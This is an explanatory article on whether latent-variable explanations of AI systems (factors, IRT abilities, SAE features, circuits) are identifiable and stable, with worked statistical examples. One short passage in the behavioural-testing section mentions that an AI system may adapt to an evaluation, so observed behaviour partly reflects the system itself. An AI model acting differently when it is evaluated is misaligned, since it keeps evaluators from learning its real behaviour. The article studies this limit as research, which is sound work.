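# Identifiability and stability of latent-variable explanations of AI systems

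## What it takes for a hidden-variable explanation to be unique and stable

A latent-variable model uses quantities that people cannot observe to explain things that they can. The oldest examples come from psychology. Schoolchildren who do well on one vocabulary test tend to do well on another, and a hidden quantity, verbal ability, would account for the correlation. Researchers now fit models of the same family to artificial intelligence systems, where the hidden quantities have names such as ability, trait, utility, reward or feature. Such a fit can be identifiable, stable, both or neither. It is identifiable if the data and the model's assumptions together allow only one explanation, and stable if repeating the work with a new random seed, a new sample or different settings gives the same explanation.

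The data from an AI system are either its behaviour (answers, scores and choices) or its activations. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) fits hidden skills, including mathematical reasoning and instruction following, to the scores of hundreds of language models on twelve benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions). *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* (2026) looks for a hidden choice of strategy behind the text a model writes. Activations are the vectors of numbers that a network computes at each layer for each token (a word or part of a word). A common tool for studying them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rebuild the activations from a few active entries in a large dictionary of directions. Researchers call these entries features and hope that each one stands for something recognisable. One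 advantage of activations over behaviour is that a researcher can overwrite them, run the rest of the network and see what changes.

### One explanation or many

*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) gives the usual formal definition of identifiability. A statistical model is a family of probability distributions P_θ, one for each value of a parameter θ, which may be a long list of numbers. The model is identifiable if P_θ₁ = P_θ₂ implies θ₁ = θ₂, meaning that different parameter values always give different distributions. This property does not depend on the estimation method or the sample size, so if a model lacks it, neither a different algorithm nor more data of the same kind can make the model identifiable.

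Their example starts with a coin, whose probability of heads can be learned as exactly as one likes by flipping it more times. They then replace the coin with a computer program that draws a hidden number z from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and prints "heads" when z is above zero. The probability of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so the program prints heads about 69% of the time both when μ = 1 and σ = 2 and when μ = 2 and σ = 4. A million runs would give a very close estimate of that probability but still wouldn't determine μ and σ individually.

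All the pairs with μ/σ = 0.5 form an equivalence class, the set of all explanations that fit the same data equally well. Researchers usually settle for identifiability up to an equivalence class if its members differ only in arbitrary conventions. Swapping two factors in a list changes nothing of substance, nor does replacing "ability" with "inability" and flipping the sign of every weight attached to it. *On the Parameter Identifiability of Partially Observed Linear Causal Models* (2024) treats the sign as minor because anyone can fix it by convention. Scale is similar. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) deals with sign flips and rescaling in a model of hidden abilities, and proves identifiability up to a class that preserves the underlying order but not the numerical values.

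Whether a symmetry is harmless depends on the question. In *Position*, McCormick (2026) considers a question about a hidden mechanism to be identified if its answer is the same for every mechanism compatible with the evidence and the stated assumptions. By that standard, an unknown scale matters if the question is whether one system is twice as able as another, but not if the question is only whether it is more able.

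Explanations in the same equivalence class can differ in substance. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call two explanations of a network incompatible when they share the same goal and the same way of simplifying but posit different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Shrinking the class generally requires stronger assumptions, as *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) notes. According to *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, the classical conditions for uniqueness generally fail for expressive pretrained language models, and the central problem becomes how to choose among many factorisations that leave the output distribution unchanged. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) treats the equivalence class itself as the result. It interprets the "true" latent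 variables in an identifiability theorem as only reference points for stating which distinctions a researcher could recover.

### Four tests and a rotation

The factor model, x = Λf + e, is the basic example of a substantive ambiguity. Here x lists a system's scores on several tests, f lists its values on the latent factors, Λ is a table of loadings (the weights with which each factor influences each score), and e is noise specific to each test. If there are two factors, uncorrelated and with variance 1, and the scores are also standardised to variance 1, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings on factor one plus the product of their loadings on factor two. These correlations are the off-diagonal entries of ΛΛᵀ.

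Suppose that there are two factors and four tests, with these loadings:

| Test | Original loadings | After rotation by 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra | (0.8, 0) | (0.57, −0.57) |
| Geometry | (0.8, 0) | (0.57, −0.57) |
| Vocabulary | (0, 0.8) | (0.57, 0.57) |
| Grammar | (0, 0.8) | (0.57, 0.57) |

The original loadings suggest separate mathematical and verbal abilities. After rotation, they suggest a single general ability that helps equally on all four tests, and a leaning towards language and away from mathematics.

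Both sets of loadings give the same correlations. The rotated loadings all have magnitude 0.8/√2, whose square is 0.32. For algebra and geometry, the original loadings give 0.8 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 0.64, and the rotated ones give 0.32 + 0.32 = 0.64. For algebra and vocabulary, the original loadings give 0.8 × 0 + 0 × 0.8 = 0, and the rotated ones give 0.32 − 0.32 = 0. The other four pairs repeat these sums, and the noise variance of each test stays at 0.36. The same holds for a rotation by any angle, not just 45 degrees. A rotation matrix R satisfies RRᵀ = I, so (ΛR)(ΛR)ᵀ = ΛRRᵀΛᵀ = ΛΛᵀ, while the factors become Rᵀf, which are still uncorrelated with variance 1. Yet the two interpretations imply different effects of training. Training that raised only the general ability would raise all four scores, while training that raised only the mathematical ability would raise two.

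Cui and Xu (2025), in *Identifiability and Inference for Generalized Latent Factor Models*, count what it takes to remove the ambiguity. If the factors may correlate, any invertible K × K matrix can play the part of R, and since such a matrix has K² free entries, at least K² constraints are necessary. With two factors that makes four. Unit variances and zero correlation use up three of them and leave the angle. One more assumption settles it. A researcher may stipulate that algebra has no loading on the second factor, which forces the two-ability reading. A colleague may stipulate instead that algebra and vocabulary load equally on the first factor, which forces the general-ability reading just as firmly. Both of them then have an identified model that fits perfectly, and the uniqueness comes from the stipulation. (How many factors to keep is a further choice, with rules of its own.)

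The scores can contain information beyond their correlations, though. If the factors and the noise are Gaussian (normally distributed), there is no such information and the angle can't be recovered. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain why the angle can be recovered when the factors are independent and non-Gaussian. A sum of independent variables is closer to a normal distribution than the variables themselves. A wrong angle mixes the factors, which makes the latent variables look more normal than the real ones, so a search for the least normal axes finds the right angle. Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, make a related case for varimax, the most popular way of choosing a rotation, which looks for axes on which each test has either a large loading or one near zero. Users value varimax because it makes factors easier to interpret. Rohe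 and Zeng argue, against what they describe as nearly a century of statistical thinking, that it does so because it performs real inference. Their argument also depends on an assumption about unobserved factors, namely that they have heavier tails than a normal distribution.

### Getting the same answer twice

Stability is a property of the fitted explanation and of the procedure that produced it. von Luxburg (2010), in *Clustering stability*, reviews the theory for clustering, where an algorithm sorts data points into K groups and the latent variable is the group to which a point belongs. The instability of the algorithm is

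Instab(K, n) = E[d(C(S), C(S′))],

the expected distance between the clusterings of two independent samples S and S′, each of size n. A sensible distance ignores harmless symmetries. The one that von Luxburg uses counts the share of points on which the two clusterings disagree after one has matched up their labels as favourably as possible. Other kinds of explanation need other distances. Psychologists compare two factors by the cosine between their columns of loadings and treat values of 0.95 or more as the same factor; the mathematical ability and the general ability in the four-test example reach 0.71. For SAEs, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) defines the stability of a feature as the probability that it reappears, by a rule based on the same cosine, in an independently trained SAE.

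A result can be stable without being identified. An analyst of the simulated coin who always sets σ to 1 will get a μ close to 0.5 from every long run of flips, even if the program uses μ = 2 and σ = 4. The runs agree because the analyst uses the same convention each time. Von Luxburg describes a case in which the stable answer is wrong. The data contain three clusters, two of them close together, and the analyst asks for two groups from K-means, an algorithm that minimises the total squared distance from the points to the centres of their groups. If the algorithm finds the best solution, it merges the two neighbouring clusters every time, so the result is perfectly stable but has the wrong number of groups. If the clusters were arranged symmetrically, no merger would be clearly better than the others, and the result would change from sample to sample.

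Conversely, an identified quantity can be unstable because the sample is small. A coin's probability of heads is identifiable, yet a coin that lands heads 70% of the time gives five or fewer heads in about 15% of ten-flip trials. Varimax rotation has a similar problem when the kurtosis κ of the factors, a measure of heavy tails that equals 3 for a normal distribution, is only slightly above 3. *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (2022) gives a sufficient sample size for k factors and n observations, which is the larger of k log(n)/(κ − 3)² and k² log²(n)/(κ − 3). Ignoring the logarithms, a drop in κ from 4 to 3.1 multiplies the first expression by 100 and the second by 10. It is unclear whether the bound is sharp, so less data may be enough.

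*Identifiability of latent variable models with flexible latent distributions* (2026) distinguishes exact identifiability from asymptotic identifiability, a weaker requirement that applies as the number of observed variables grows.

### Four ways for an explanation to fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on the statistics of explaining neural networks, separates four failures that researchers often group together as fragility. Estimation error covers variation across seeds, datasets and settings, along with missing statistical corrections. In the four-test example, with only thirty systems tested, the measured correlation between algebra and vocabulary would typically differ from its true value of zero by almost 0.2. Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted form fits poorly. For example, a single factor cannot reproduce the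 correlations among the four tests. For algebra and vocabulary to have zero correlation, one of them would need a loading of zero, and that test could then not correlate at 0.64 with its partner.

Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well, as with the rotated factors. The remaining failure is a mismatch between what a researcher measures and what they claim. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports an example from benchmark scores, where a factor interpreted as a capability in latent factor models actually reflects the scale of the language models. Such a factor may be stable and fit well even though it is mislabeled.

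In the position paper's formula, a researcher chooses a distribution μ of questions to ask about the system, a set E of admissible explanations, and a measure D of the error between the system's true answer and the answer that an explanation e predicts. The risk L(e) is the average of D over questions drawn from μ. Misspecification means that the lowest risk within E is still high. Non-identifiability means that several members of E attain the lowest risk and differ by more than an acceptable symmetry. Estimation error is the difference between the explanation found from a finite sample and the one that minimises the risk. A mismatch means that the researcher has minimised the risk for one set of questions and drawn a conclusion about another, so it does not show up in L. Of the four problems, only estimation error reliably shrinks with more data of the same kind.

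### Too few constraints, or too many mechanisms

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two kinds of non-identifiability, underspecification and overdetermination. In underspecification, the data constrain the explanation too little, so too many models fit. This mainly affects methods that predict something from behaviour or activations, such as SAEs, and the paper proposes restricting the admissible explanations through regularisation, capacity limits or a minimality requirement. In overdetermination, the system itself contains several mechanisms that would each suffice to produce the behaviour. This mainly affects causal methods, which switch components off and observe the output, and the paper recommends asking richer questions, typically through more targeted interventions.

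A toy network illustrates the second problem. The input X is 0 or 1, two internal nodes A and B each copy X, and the output is 1 if A or B is 1. A researcher tests a candidate circuit, a subset of the internal nodes that supposedly produces the behaviour, by setting the other internal nodes to 0 and checking whether the output still equals X. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all pass. A preference for small circuits eliminates {A, B}, but no criterion that treats A and B alike can choose between {A} and {B}, since the two nodes are interchangeable. If the researcher then forces A to 1 whatever the input, the network always outputs 1, but the circuit {B} predicts an output equal to X, which is wrong when X is 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out {A} in the same way. These tests leave only {A, B}, which the preference for small circuits had eliminated.

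As long as some admissible explanation is exactly right, further questions can only shrink the set of explanations that fit perfectly. In large networks, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate redundant pathways, as the paper concedes. Restricting the class of admissible explanations also has a drawback, because it relies on assumptions. McCormick points out that a preference for simplicity is itself an identifying assumption, and the position paper asks researchers to report such restrictions as assumptions rather than findings.

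New evidence can also cure underspecification, so the pairing of problems with remedies is not strict. McCormick's example is a simulation of Gregor Mendel's pea plants. When hybrids are crossed, Mendel's rule of inheritance predicts round yellow, round green, wrinkled yellow and wrinkled green offspring in the ratio 9:3:3:1. A rival model without inheritance predicts the same ratio by flipping two weighted coins, one for shape and one for color, that each give the dominant trait with probability 3/4. Counting more offspring of the same cross cannot distinguish the models, but crossing a hybrid with a wrinkled green plant can, because Mendel's rule then predicts four equal groups while the coin model still predicts 9:3:3:1.

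McCormick trained small neural networks on each kind of data, in sets of 60 with different seeds, and compared their predictions about that cross. McCormick measured disagreement as the average distance between one network's four predicted probabilities and the mean prediction, summed over the four. Among networks whose fit was close to the best, disagreement was 0.095 when the data held only offspring of the hybrid cross and 0.029 when they also held other crosses with labels, so most of the disagreement came from missing evidence.

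Tests of an AI system's behaviour have the same limit. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that more data from the same evaluation cannot distinguish between latent properties that produce the same behaviour in that evaluation. A system may also adapt to the evaluation, so what researchers observe depends partly on the system itself.

### An explanation of a network that has learned nothing

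The position paper takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis, without correction for the number of comparisons, found regions of the salmon's brain that predicted the emotions in the photographs.

The equivalent for AI uses BERT, an older language model, with random instead of trained weights. The experimenters ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it, averaged the activations over each sentence, and correlated the main directions of variation in every layer with whether the review was positive. Some correlations passed the usual threshold of p < 0.05, but the experimenters deliberately did not correct for multiple comparisons and do not expect these correlations to remain significant if corrected. A probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict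 a label from activations, also reached a nontrivial accuracy on held-out sentences. This result is harder to dismiss, because the reviews' words differ before the network processes them, and random layers can preserve such differences.

A follow-up experiment compared probes on the trained BERT with probes on 100 random re-initialisations. The p-value is (1 + m)/101, where m is the number of random networks that score at least as well as the trained one. Probes on every trained layer beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on the random networks. The later layers did show an upward trend. Under the same test, probes for parts of speech did beat the random networks in the middle layers, and probes for the latitude and longitude of place names in Pythia-160m, another small language model, clearly beat them in the final layers.

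Under the paper's classification, the random-BERT result combines estimation error with a mismatch, since being able to read sentiment off the activations is taken as evidence that the network computes sentiment. The result does not demonstrate non-identifiability, and even if an explanation does better than a hundred random networks, competing explanations may do so too.

### Generic checks

The most direct check on stability is to refit with new seeds or new samples. Von Luxburg lists subsampling, added noise and the bootstrap (resampling with replacement) as ways to perturb the data, and warns that too large a change destroys the structure while too small a change guarantees trivial agreement. Fitting separately to two halves of the data avoids overlap between the samples but leaves each fit with half the data. The comparison has to measure the specific thing claimed to be stable, since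 an average can stay nearly constant while individual features change. In *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?* (2026), the average recovery score of SAE features differed by at most 0.0054 between three seeds, but 55% of the 384 features studied appeared with at least one seed but not all three.

Seeds are only one source of variation. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) derived claims about one circuit task in the small language model GPT-2 from 7,561 defensible combinations of analytic choices, and 73.2% of pairs of combinations led to different claims. The seed in that study determined the sample of prompts. Holding it fixed lowered the figure by 0.1 percentage points, while holding the evaluation metric fixed lowered it to 59.4%.

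Researchers can use simulated data to test whether a method finds the true latent variables, because they built those variables into the data. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on four SAE designs in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. Three of the designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, despite explaining about 71% of the variance.

A null model is a system or dataset that researchers know to lack the structure being tested for. Even stability scores should be compared with one, because von Luxburg notes that instability rises with the number of groups in data without any clusters, so a raw score misleads. The null also has to match the object of study. Mahale's circuits looked less consistent than random ones until the comparison held circuit size fixed. The claims then differed in 27% of pairs for the discovered circuits and 42% for the random ones.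 For SAEs, the natural null is a network with random weights, and *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that SAE features from such a network can get interpretability scores surprisingly close to those from a trained network.

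## Abilities inferred from capability benchmark scores

Most claims about the general abilities of language models start from a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. Models that score well on one benchmark usually score well on the others, and factor analysis explains these correlations with a few latent abilities. Researchers disagree about how many there are, with published answers including one ability, three abilities, and a general ability plus a separate one for each benchmark.

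### Choosing the number of factors

Analysts usually standardise the scores, so that each benchmark has variance 1 and ten benchmarks have a total variance of 10. They compute the correlations between benchmarks and find the weighted combination of scores (with squared weights that sum to 1) that captures the most variance, then the next such combination, and so on. The amounts captured are the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. Principal axis factoring, a common extraction method, replaces the ones on the diagonal of this matrix with estimates of the variance that each benchmark shares with the others, and repeats the calculation until the estimates stop changing much. Noise specific to one benchmark is then less likely to be mistaken for an ability.

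Ten benchmarks always give ten eigenvalues, so the analyst needs a rule for which factors to keep. In parallel analysis, the analyst simulates many tables of the same size with unrelated columns, and keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue exceeds what chance produces at the same position. The threshold is higher when there are fewer models, because small samples contain larger accidental correlations. For ten unrelated benchmarks, the largest eigenvalue averages a little over 2 with 26 models and about 1.5 with 156.

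Other rules start from a proposed structure, such as a single factor, and measure how badly it reproduces the correlations. The usual measure of misfit, χ², is on average about equal to the number of degrees of freedom, df, if the structure is right. The root mean square error of approximation spreads any excess over the degrees of freedom and the number of rows N:

RMSEA = √(max(χ² − df, 0) / (df × (N − 1))).

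The comparative fit index compares the excess with that of a baseline structure in which no two benchmarks correlate:

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²₀ − df₀),

where the subscript 0 marks the baseline and negative excesses count as zero. By convention, an RMSEA below about 0.06 and a CFI above about 0.95 indicate a good fit.

All three rules assume that the rows are independent draws from a population of models. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) points out that leaderboards violate this assumption, since many entries are fine-tuned versions, merges or compressed copies of a small number of base models. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a table lists 26 independent models six times each, for 156 rows. The correlations are the same as those for the 26 models alone, so chance still produces eigenvalues above 2. But parallel analysis simulates 156 independent rows and keeps factors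 with eigenvalues above about 1.5, so it tends to keep factors that arise by chance.

The fit indices are distorted in the same direction. A single factor on ten benchmarks leaves 35 degrees of freedom, so if one factor is correct, χ² is about 35 for the 26 models and RMSEA is about 0. Copying the rows multiplies χ² by 155/25, to 217, and raises RMSEA to 0.18. If the benchmarks correlate at 0.75, CFI drops to about 0.9. Both values would suggest that more factors are needed, even though one is correct. Real fine-tunes differ from their base models, so the distortion on a leaderboard is milder, but its size is hard to know without a record of which models descend from which.

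A short table without copies has the reverse problem. Weak factors fall below its high chance threshold, and the χ² test has little power to reject a wrong structure.

### One factor, three or seven

Burnell and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models and extracted three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, emphasised what the scores have in common and asked in their subtitle whether it indicates general intelligence or only achievement.

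Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, applied principal axis factoring to the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis indicated one factor, which accounted for 75% of the total variance. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on this factor. This sample is much larger than the earlier one of 29, and the general factor is too strong to be due to chance.

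The evidence against a second factor is weaker. If the first factor takes 7.5 of the 10 units of variance, at most 2.5 remain for the others. In the classic version of parallel analysis, the second eigenvalue must exceed the second eigenvalue of a random table, which is about 1.3 for this number of rows and columns. A second ability would need more than half of the remaining variance to pass this test, so a real but modest ability, such as one that affects only two or three benchmarks, could easily fail it.

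Hardy and colleagues analyzed individual answers rather than benchmark averages. They used data on more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, covering six benchmarks: IFEval (following instructions), BBH (hard reasoning tasks), MATH Level 5, GPQA (graduate-level science), MuSR (reasoning about long stories) and MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge). They compared six factor structures using confirmatory factor analysis, in which the analyst specifies in advance which questions may load on which factors. They fitted each structure to random subsets of the questions and averaged the results. In the table, AUC is the chance that a structure gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher probability of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one, among answers held out of the fit. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

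| Structure | RMSEA | Held-out AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Six unrelated benchmark factors | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| General factor acting through six benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Six correlated benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| General factor plus six unrelated benchmark factors (bifactor) | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Bifactor with correlated benchmark factors | 0.04 | 0.77 |

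The two criteria rank the structures differently. The most flexible structure has the best RMSEA but predicts held-out answers poorly, and three other structures tie with an RMSEA of 0.05. The bifactor structure and the structure with six unrelated factors are indistinguishable on held-out prediction, although the latter has the worst RMSEA. Hardy and colleagues chose the bifactor structure as a compromise between fit, prediction, simplicity and interpretability, and caution that selecting a structure does not establish what exists. With human data, bifactor structures tend to exaggerate the general factor and to absorb leftover dependence between questions. Nobody has studied whether they do so with language models.

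A permutation test weakens the case for the benchmark factors in particular. When Hardy and colleagues randomly assigned questions to benchmarks and refitted, flexible structures could still fit well. Part of their good fit therefore comes from spare parameters, and the benchmark labels explain only some of the dependence left after the general factor. All six structures also underestimated how strongly questions from different benchmarks are related. The general factor was stable when the questions were resampled, but resampling questions does not account for similarities between related models. The analysis corrects for shared origin only in later stages, after the structure has been chosen.

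Some of the disagreement between these studies comes from the models they sample. Suppose that each of two benchmark scores is the sum of a general ability and an independent part specific to that benchmark, with variance 1. In a sample that ranges from tiny to very large models, the general ability might have variance 3, so the scores correlate at 3/4 = 0.75. Among models of similar size, its variance might be only 0.5, and the correlation drops to 0.5/1.5 = 0.33. The general ability affects the scores in the same way in both samples, but it accounts for most of their variance only in the first.

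The choice of benchmarks also matters, because factor analysis can find only abilities that at least some of the benchmarks measure. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted Raven's matrices, a classic test of abstract reasoning in which the participant completes a pattern, and found that scores on the image version had a correlation of 0.09 with the average score on eleven standard benchmarks. This estimate is rough because the comparison covered at most ten models. Still, a table with several such tests could well need a second factor, while another mathematics or science exam would mainly strengthen the first.

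The remaining source of disagreement is the form of the statistical model, and the dispute about language model size shows how much this choice matters. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* argues that ordinary factor analysis is flawed because it omits a language model's number of parameters, which has no counterpart in human testing. In the paper's structured capabilities model, size helps determine latent capabilities, as in scaling laws (the regular relationships between a language model's size and its performance), and these capabilities determine benchmark scores, up to measurement error. When fitted to results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, the structured capabilities model has no dominant factor and does better than ordinary factor analysis on fit indices that penalise complexity. It also predicts held-out benchmarks more accurately than an approach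 that derives capabilities from principal components and relates them to performance with scaling laws.

Hardy and colleagues also used the Open LLM Leaderboard and found that the general factor rises steeply with size, by 1.05 units for each tenfold increase in parameters. They kept the factor and interpreted the slope as the effect of scale on general ability. In their regression, the factor also varies among models of equal size. Models that have only been pretrained score 1.19 units lower after adjustment for size, a larger difference than the one associated with a tenfold increase in parameters. These associations come from uncontrolled data with unreliable labels, but they are evidence that the factor reflects more than parameter count. Neither statistical model establishes whether to call the factor an ability or a summary of everything that developers improve together.

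Hardy and colleagues ranked models by the general factor instead of the leaderboard average. The two rankings correlated at 0.86, but only one model in the top 1% stayed there.

### Ability and difficulty on an arbitrary scale

Item response theory (IRT) predicts each answer from the ability of the respondent and the properties of the question. Psychologists developed it for exams, and researchers now fit it to capability benchmarks and to safety benchmarks. In the two-parameter model, the probability of a correct answer is

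P = σ(a(θ − b)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here θ is the model's ability, and b and a are the question's difficulty and discrimination. Discrimination determines how sharply the probability of a correct answer rises with ability. If θ = 1, b = 0.2 and a = 1.5, the term inside σ is 1.5 × (1 − 0.2) = 1.2 and P is 0.77.

Multiplying θ and b by 15 and adding 100 puts ability on a scale like that of IQ. Ability becomes 115 and difficulty becomes 103. Dividing discrimination by 15 gives 0.1, and 0.1 × (115 − 103) is again 1.2. In general, for any nonzero c and any d, replacing θ with cθ + d, b with cb + d and a with a/c leaves every probability unchanged, though a negative c reverses the scale.

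As with any latent variable whose scale is a convention, ratios of differences between abilities are meaningful, but ratios of the abilities themselves are not. If the gap between two models is twice the gap between two others, it remains so after any shift and rescaling. This depends on the assumption that the curve is logistic. If an analyst lets the data determine the shape of the curve, any order-preserving transformation of θ fits equally well, so the data determine only the ranking of the models.

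Analysts usually fix the scale by giving θ a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the sample. The scale then depends on which models are in the sample. A model's θ can fall from one edition of a leaderboard to the next because stronger models have joined, even if its answers are the same.

### How three questions can be enough

Fixing the scale does not guarantee that the remaining parameters are unique. In *Latency-Response Theory Model*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove uniqueness for a statistical model that uses both the correctness of answers and the length of the chain of thought, the reasoning a language model writes before it answers. Each language model has an ability θ and a speed τ. The probability of a correct answer is Φ(aθ + b), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and b now measures easiness. The logarithm of the reasoning length is normally distributed around ω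 − φτ, where ω sets the typical length for the question and φ is its sensitivity to speed. Across language models, θ and τ follow a joint normal distribution with means of 0, variances of 1 and a correlation ρ.

By the theorem, the model is identifiable if at least three questions have a nonzero a, at least three have a nonzero φ, and the values of a and the values of φ each have a positive sum. The positive sums only rule out the backwards scale.

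At least three questions are needed for the same algebraic reason as in factor analysis. Because ability is normally distributed, the rates of correct answers to a pair of questions determine a correlation for that pair. This correlation is the product of the two questions' loadings, each equal to a/√(1 + a²). Suppose that three questions have loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. Their correlations are 0.48, 0.40 and 0.30, and the square of the first loading is 0.48 × 0.40 / 0.30 = 0.64, so the first loading is 0.8. With only the first two questions, the correlation of 0.48 could come from loadings of 0.8 and 0.6 or from loadings of 0.96 and 0.5.

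Xu and colleagues fitted the statistical model to four sets of competition mathematics problems. The estimated ρ was strongly negative in all four, and more so for harder problems, so more able models tended to write longer reasoning. This correlation makes the estimates of ability more precise. The prior distribution contributes 1/(1 − ρ²) to the precision of θ, which is 1 if ρ is zero and 2.8 if ρ is −0.8. The correlation also means that if two models give identical answers, the one that wrote more receives the higher ability estimate. The theorem guarantees that this ability is well defined within the statistical model, but not that length should count towards it.

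The data do not fully match the theorem's assumptions either. The model treats language models as independent, but the study's 138 respondents come from just over 80 open models that the researchers queried with two kinds of prompt.

### When the distribution of ability is unknown

That proof relies heavily on the assumption that ability is normally distributed, which has little justification on a leaderboard, where a mixture of small and large models could easily produce two peaks. *Identifiability of latent variable models with flexible latent distributions* examines the case where the analyst estimates the distribution from the answers instead of assuming its form. The paper covers right-or-wrong answers with any number of latent abilities. It fixes the means, variances and correlations of the abilities, and treats solutions that differ only by a rotation as the same.

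Under these conditions, exact identifiability fails for almost every set of question parameters. Any sufficiently close alternative set can be paired with some distribution of abilities so that each pattern of answers has the same probability as under the original model. The exceptions are degenerate cases, such as two identical questions, which together have measure zero.

Ten questions have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns of right and wrong answers, so even infinitely many respondents provide only 1,023 independent numbers. That is too few to determine the distribution of ability, which is a curve that can vary in infinitely many ways. The paper's worked example starts with normally distributed ability and makes one question slightly easier. A small change to the ability curve between −1 and 1 then restores the original probability of every pattern. This change can also preserve the mean,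 the variance and as many higher moments as one likes, so specifying a few more features of the distribution does not solve the problem.

The same paper proves that the ambiguity shrinks quickly as the number of questions grows. With p questions, two sets of parameters that fit equally well differ by at most C exp(−c(log p)²), for some constants c and C. This bound eventually falls below 1/p, 1/p² and every higher power of 1/p. In simulations with one ability and six questions, the tolerated change along one path was about 10⁻³⁴. It was larger with three abilities, because a distribution over three dimensions can compensate in more ways. The sampling error from a thousand independent models is on the order of 0.03, so for benchmarks with hundreds of questions and one strong ability, sampling error is a far more serious problem than this ambiguity.

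The guarantee requires, among other things, that each ability influence a substantial share of the questions and that the tails of the distribution be no heavier than those of a normal distribution. It also restricts the response curve, allowing the logistic curve but not the cumulative normal curve in the latency-response model, because the ratio of that curve's second derivative to its first grows without limit. The impossibility result applies to the cumulative normal curve. If Xu and colleagues dropped the assumption of normality and used only the answers, their three questions would no longer guarantee uniqueness, and the guarantee described here would not limit the resulting ambiguity. Neither result takes into account the additional information in reasoning lengths.

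The distribution of ability is harder to determine than the question parameters. The bound on its ambiguity shrinks only as 1/√p, where p is the number of questions, so a hundredfold increase in questions reduces the bound tenfold. A claim that models fall into two distinct classes of ability therefore needs far more questions than a claim about which questions discriminate well.

The number of abilities is also ambiguous. A latent-variable model with an extra weak ability, which has small loadings on all questions, can give exactly the same answer probabilities as one that omits it and slightly changes the distribution of the other abilities. Even an infinite sample of AI systems could not reveal the extra ability in this case, whereas parallel analysis may miss a weak factor because the sample is small.

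### Maps of models and questions

In the two-parameter model with positive discriminations, a model with higher θ has a better chance on every question. Real models often trade places from one question to the next. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, represent such differences with a latent-space item response model, which places models and questions on a common map. They fitted it to the answers of 1,348 models to 5,761 BBH questions. The log-odds that model m answers question i correctly are

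θₘ + βᵢ − ‖zₘ − wᵢ‖,

where θₘ is the overall effect of the model, βᵢ is the easiness of the question, and the last term is the distance between their positions zₘ and wᵢ in two dimensions.

The distance between a model and a question can be interpreted directly because it appears in the formula. If two questions are equally easy and lie at distances 1 and 3 from a model, the model's odds of success are e² ≈ 7.4 times higher on the nearer one. Closeness between questions can be interpreted indirectly, since two questions close together have similar distances to every model. Position along an axis has no interpretation because rotating, reflecting or sliding the whole map preserves every distance, so Luo and colleagues omit the axes from their figures. Stretching the map would change the predictions, because each unit of distance lowers the log-odds of success by one.

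The overall effect θₘ does not measure ability on its own, because a larger θₘ can offset most of the change when a model moves far away from all the questions and its distances grow by similar amounts. Luo and colleagues use a model's effect minus its average distance as the score. A distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 has a θ of 3.89 and an average distance of 4.81, while a fine-tuned version of Microsoft's small model Phi-3 has −0.62 and 2.71. The two models differ by 4.5 in effect but only 2.4 in score.

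The neighbourhoods were partly disappointing because questions often lay near others with the same correct answer. In Web of Lies, a BBH task about who is telling the truth, one model got all 122 questions right whose answer was "Yes" and none of the 128 whose answer was "No", while another did the opposite. On an index of grouping by correct answer, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect grouping, yes-or-no questions scored 0.96. The index fell to 0.37 when Luo and colleagues added a term for each model's tendency to do better on particular answers, and to 0.11 when they let that tendency differ by task.

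That addition changed the ranking considerably. The DeepSeek and Phi models differ by only 14 correct answers in total. They rank 344th and 396th when the score includes the answer tendencies, and 97th and 814th when it does not. Across five solutions, four of them from perturbed starting points, the ranks without the tendencies barely changed, with DeepSeek staying at 97th and Phi moving between 814th and 816th. But Luo and colleagues state that their numerical checks do not establish a unique decomposition, and some details varied more, by as much as 0.56 in log-odds for one small group of questions.

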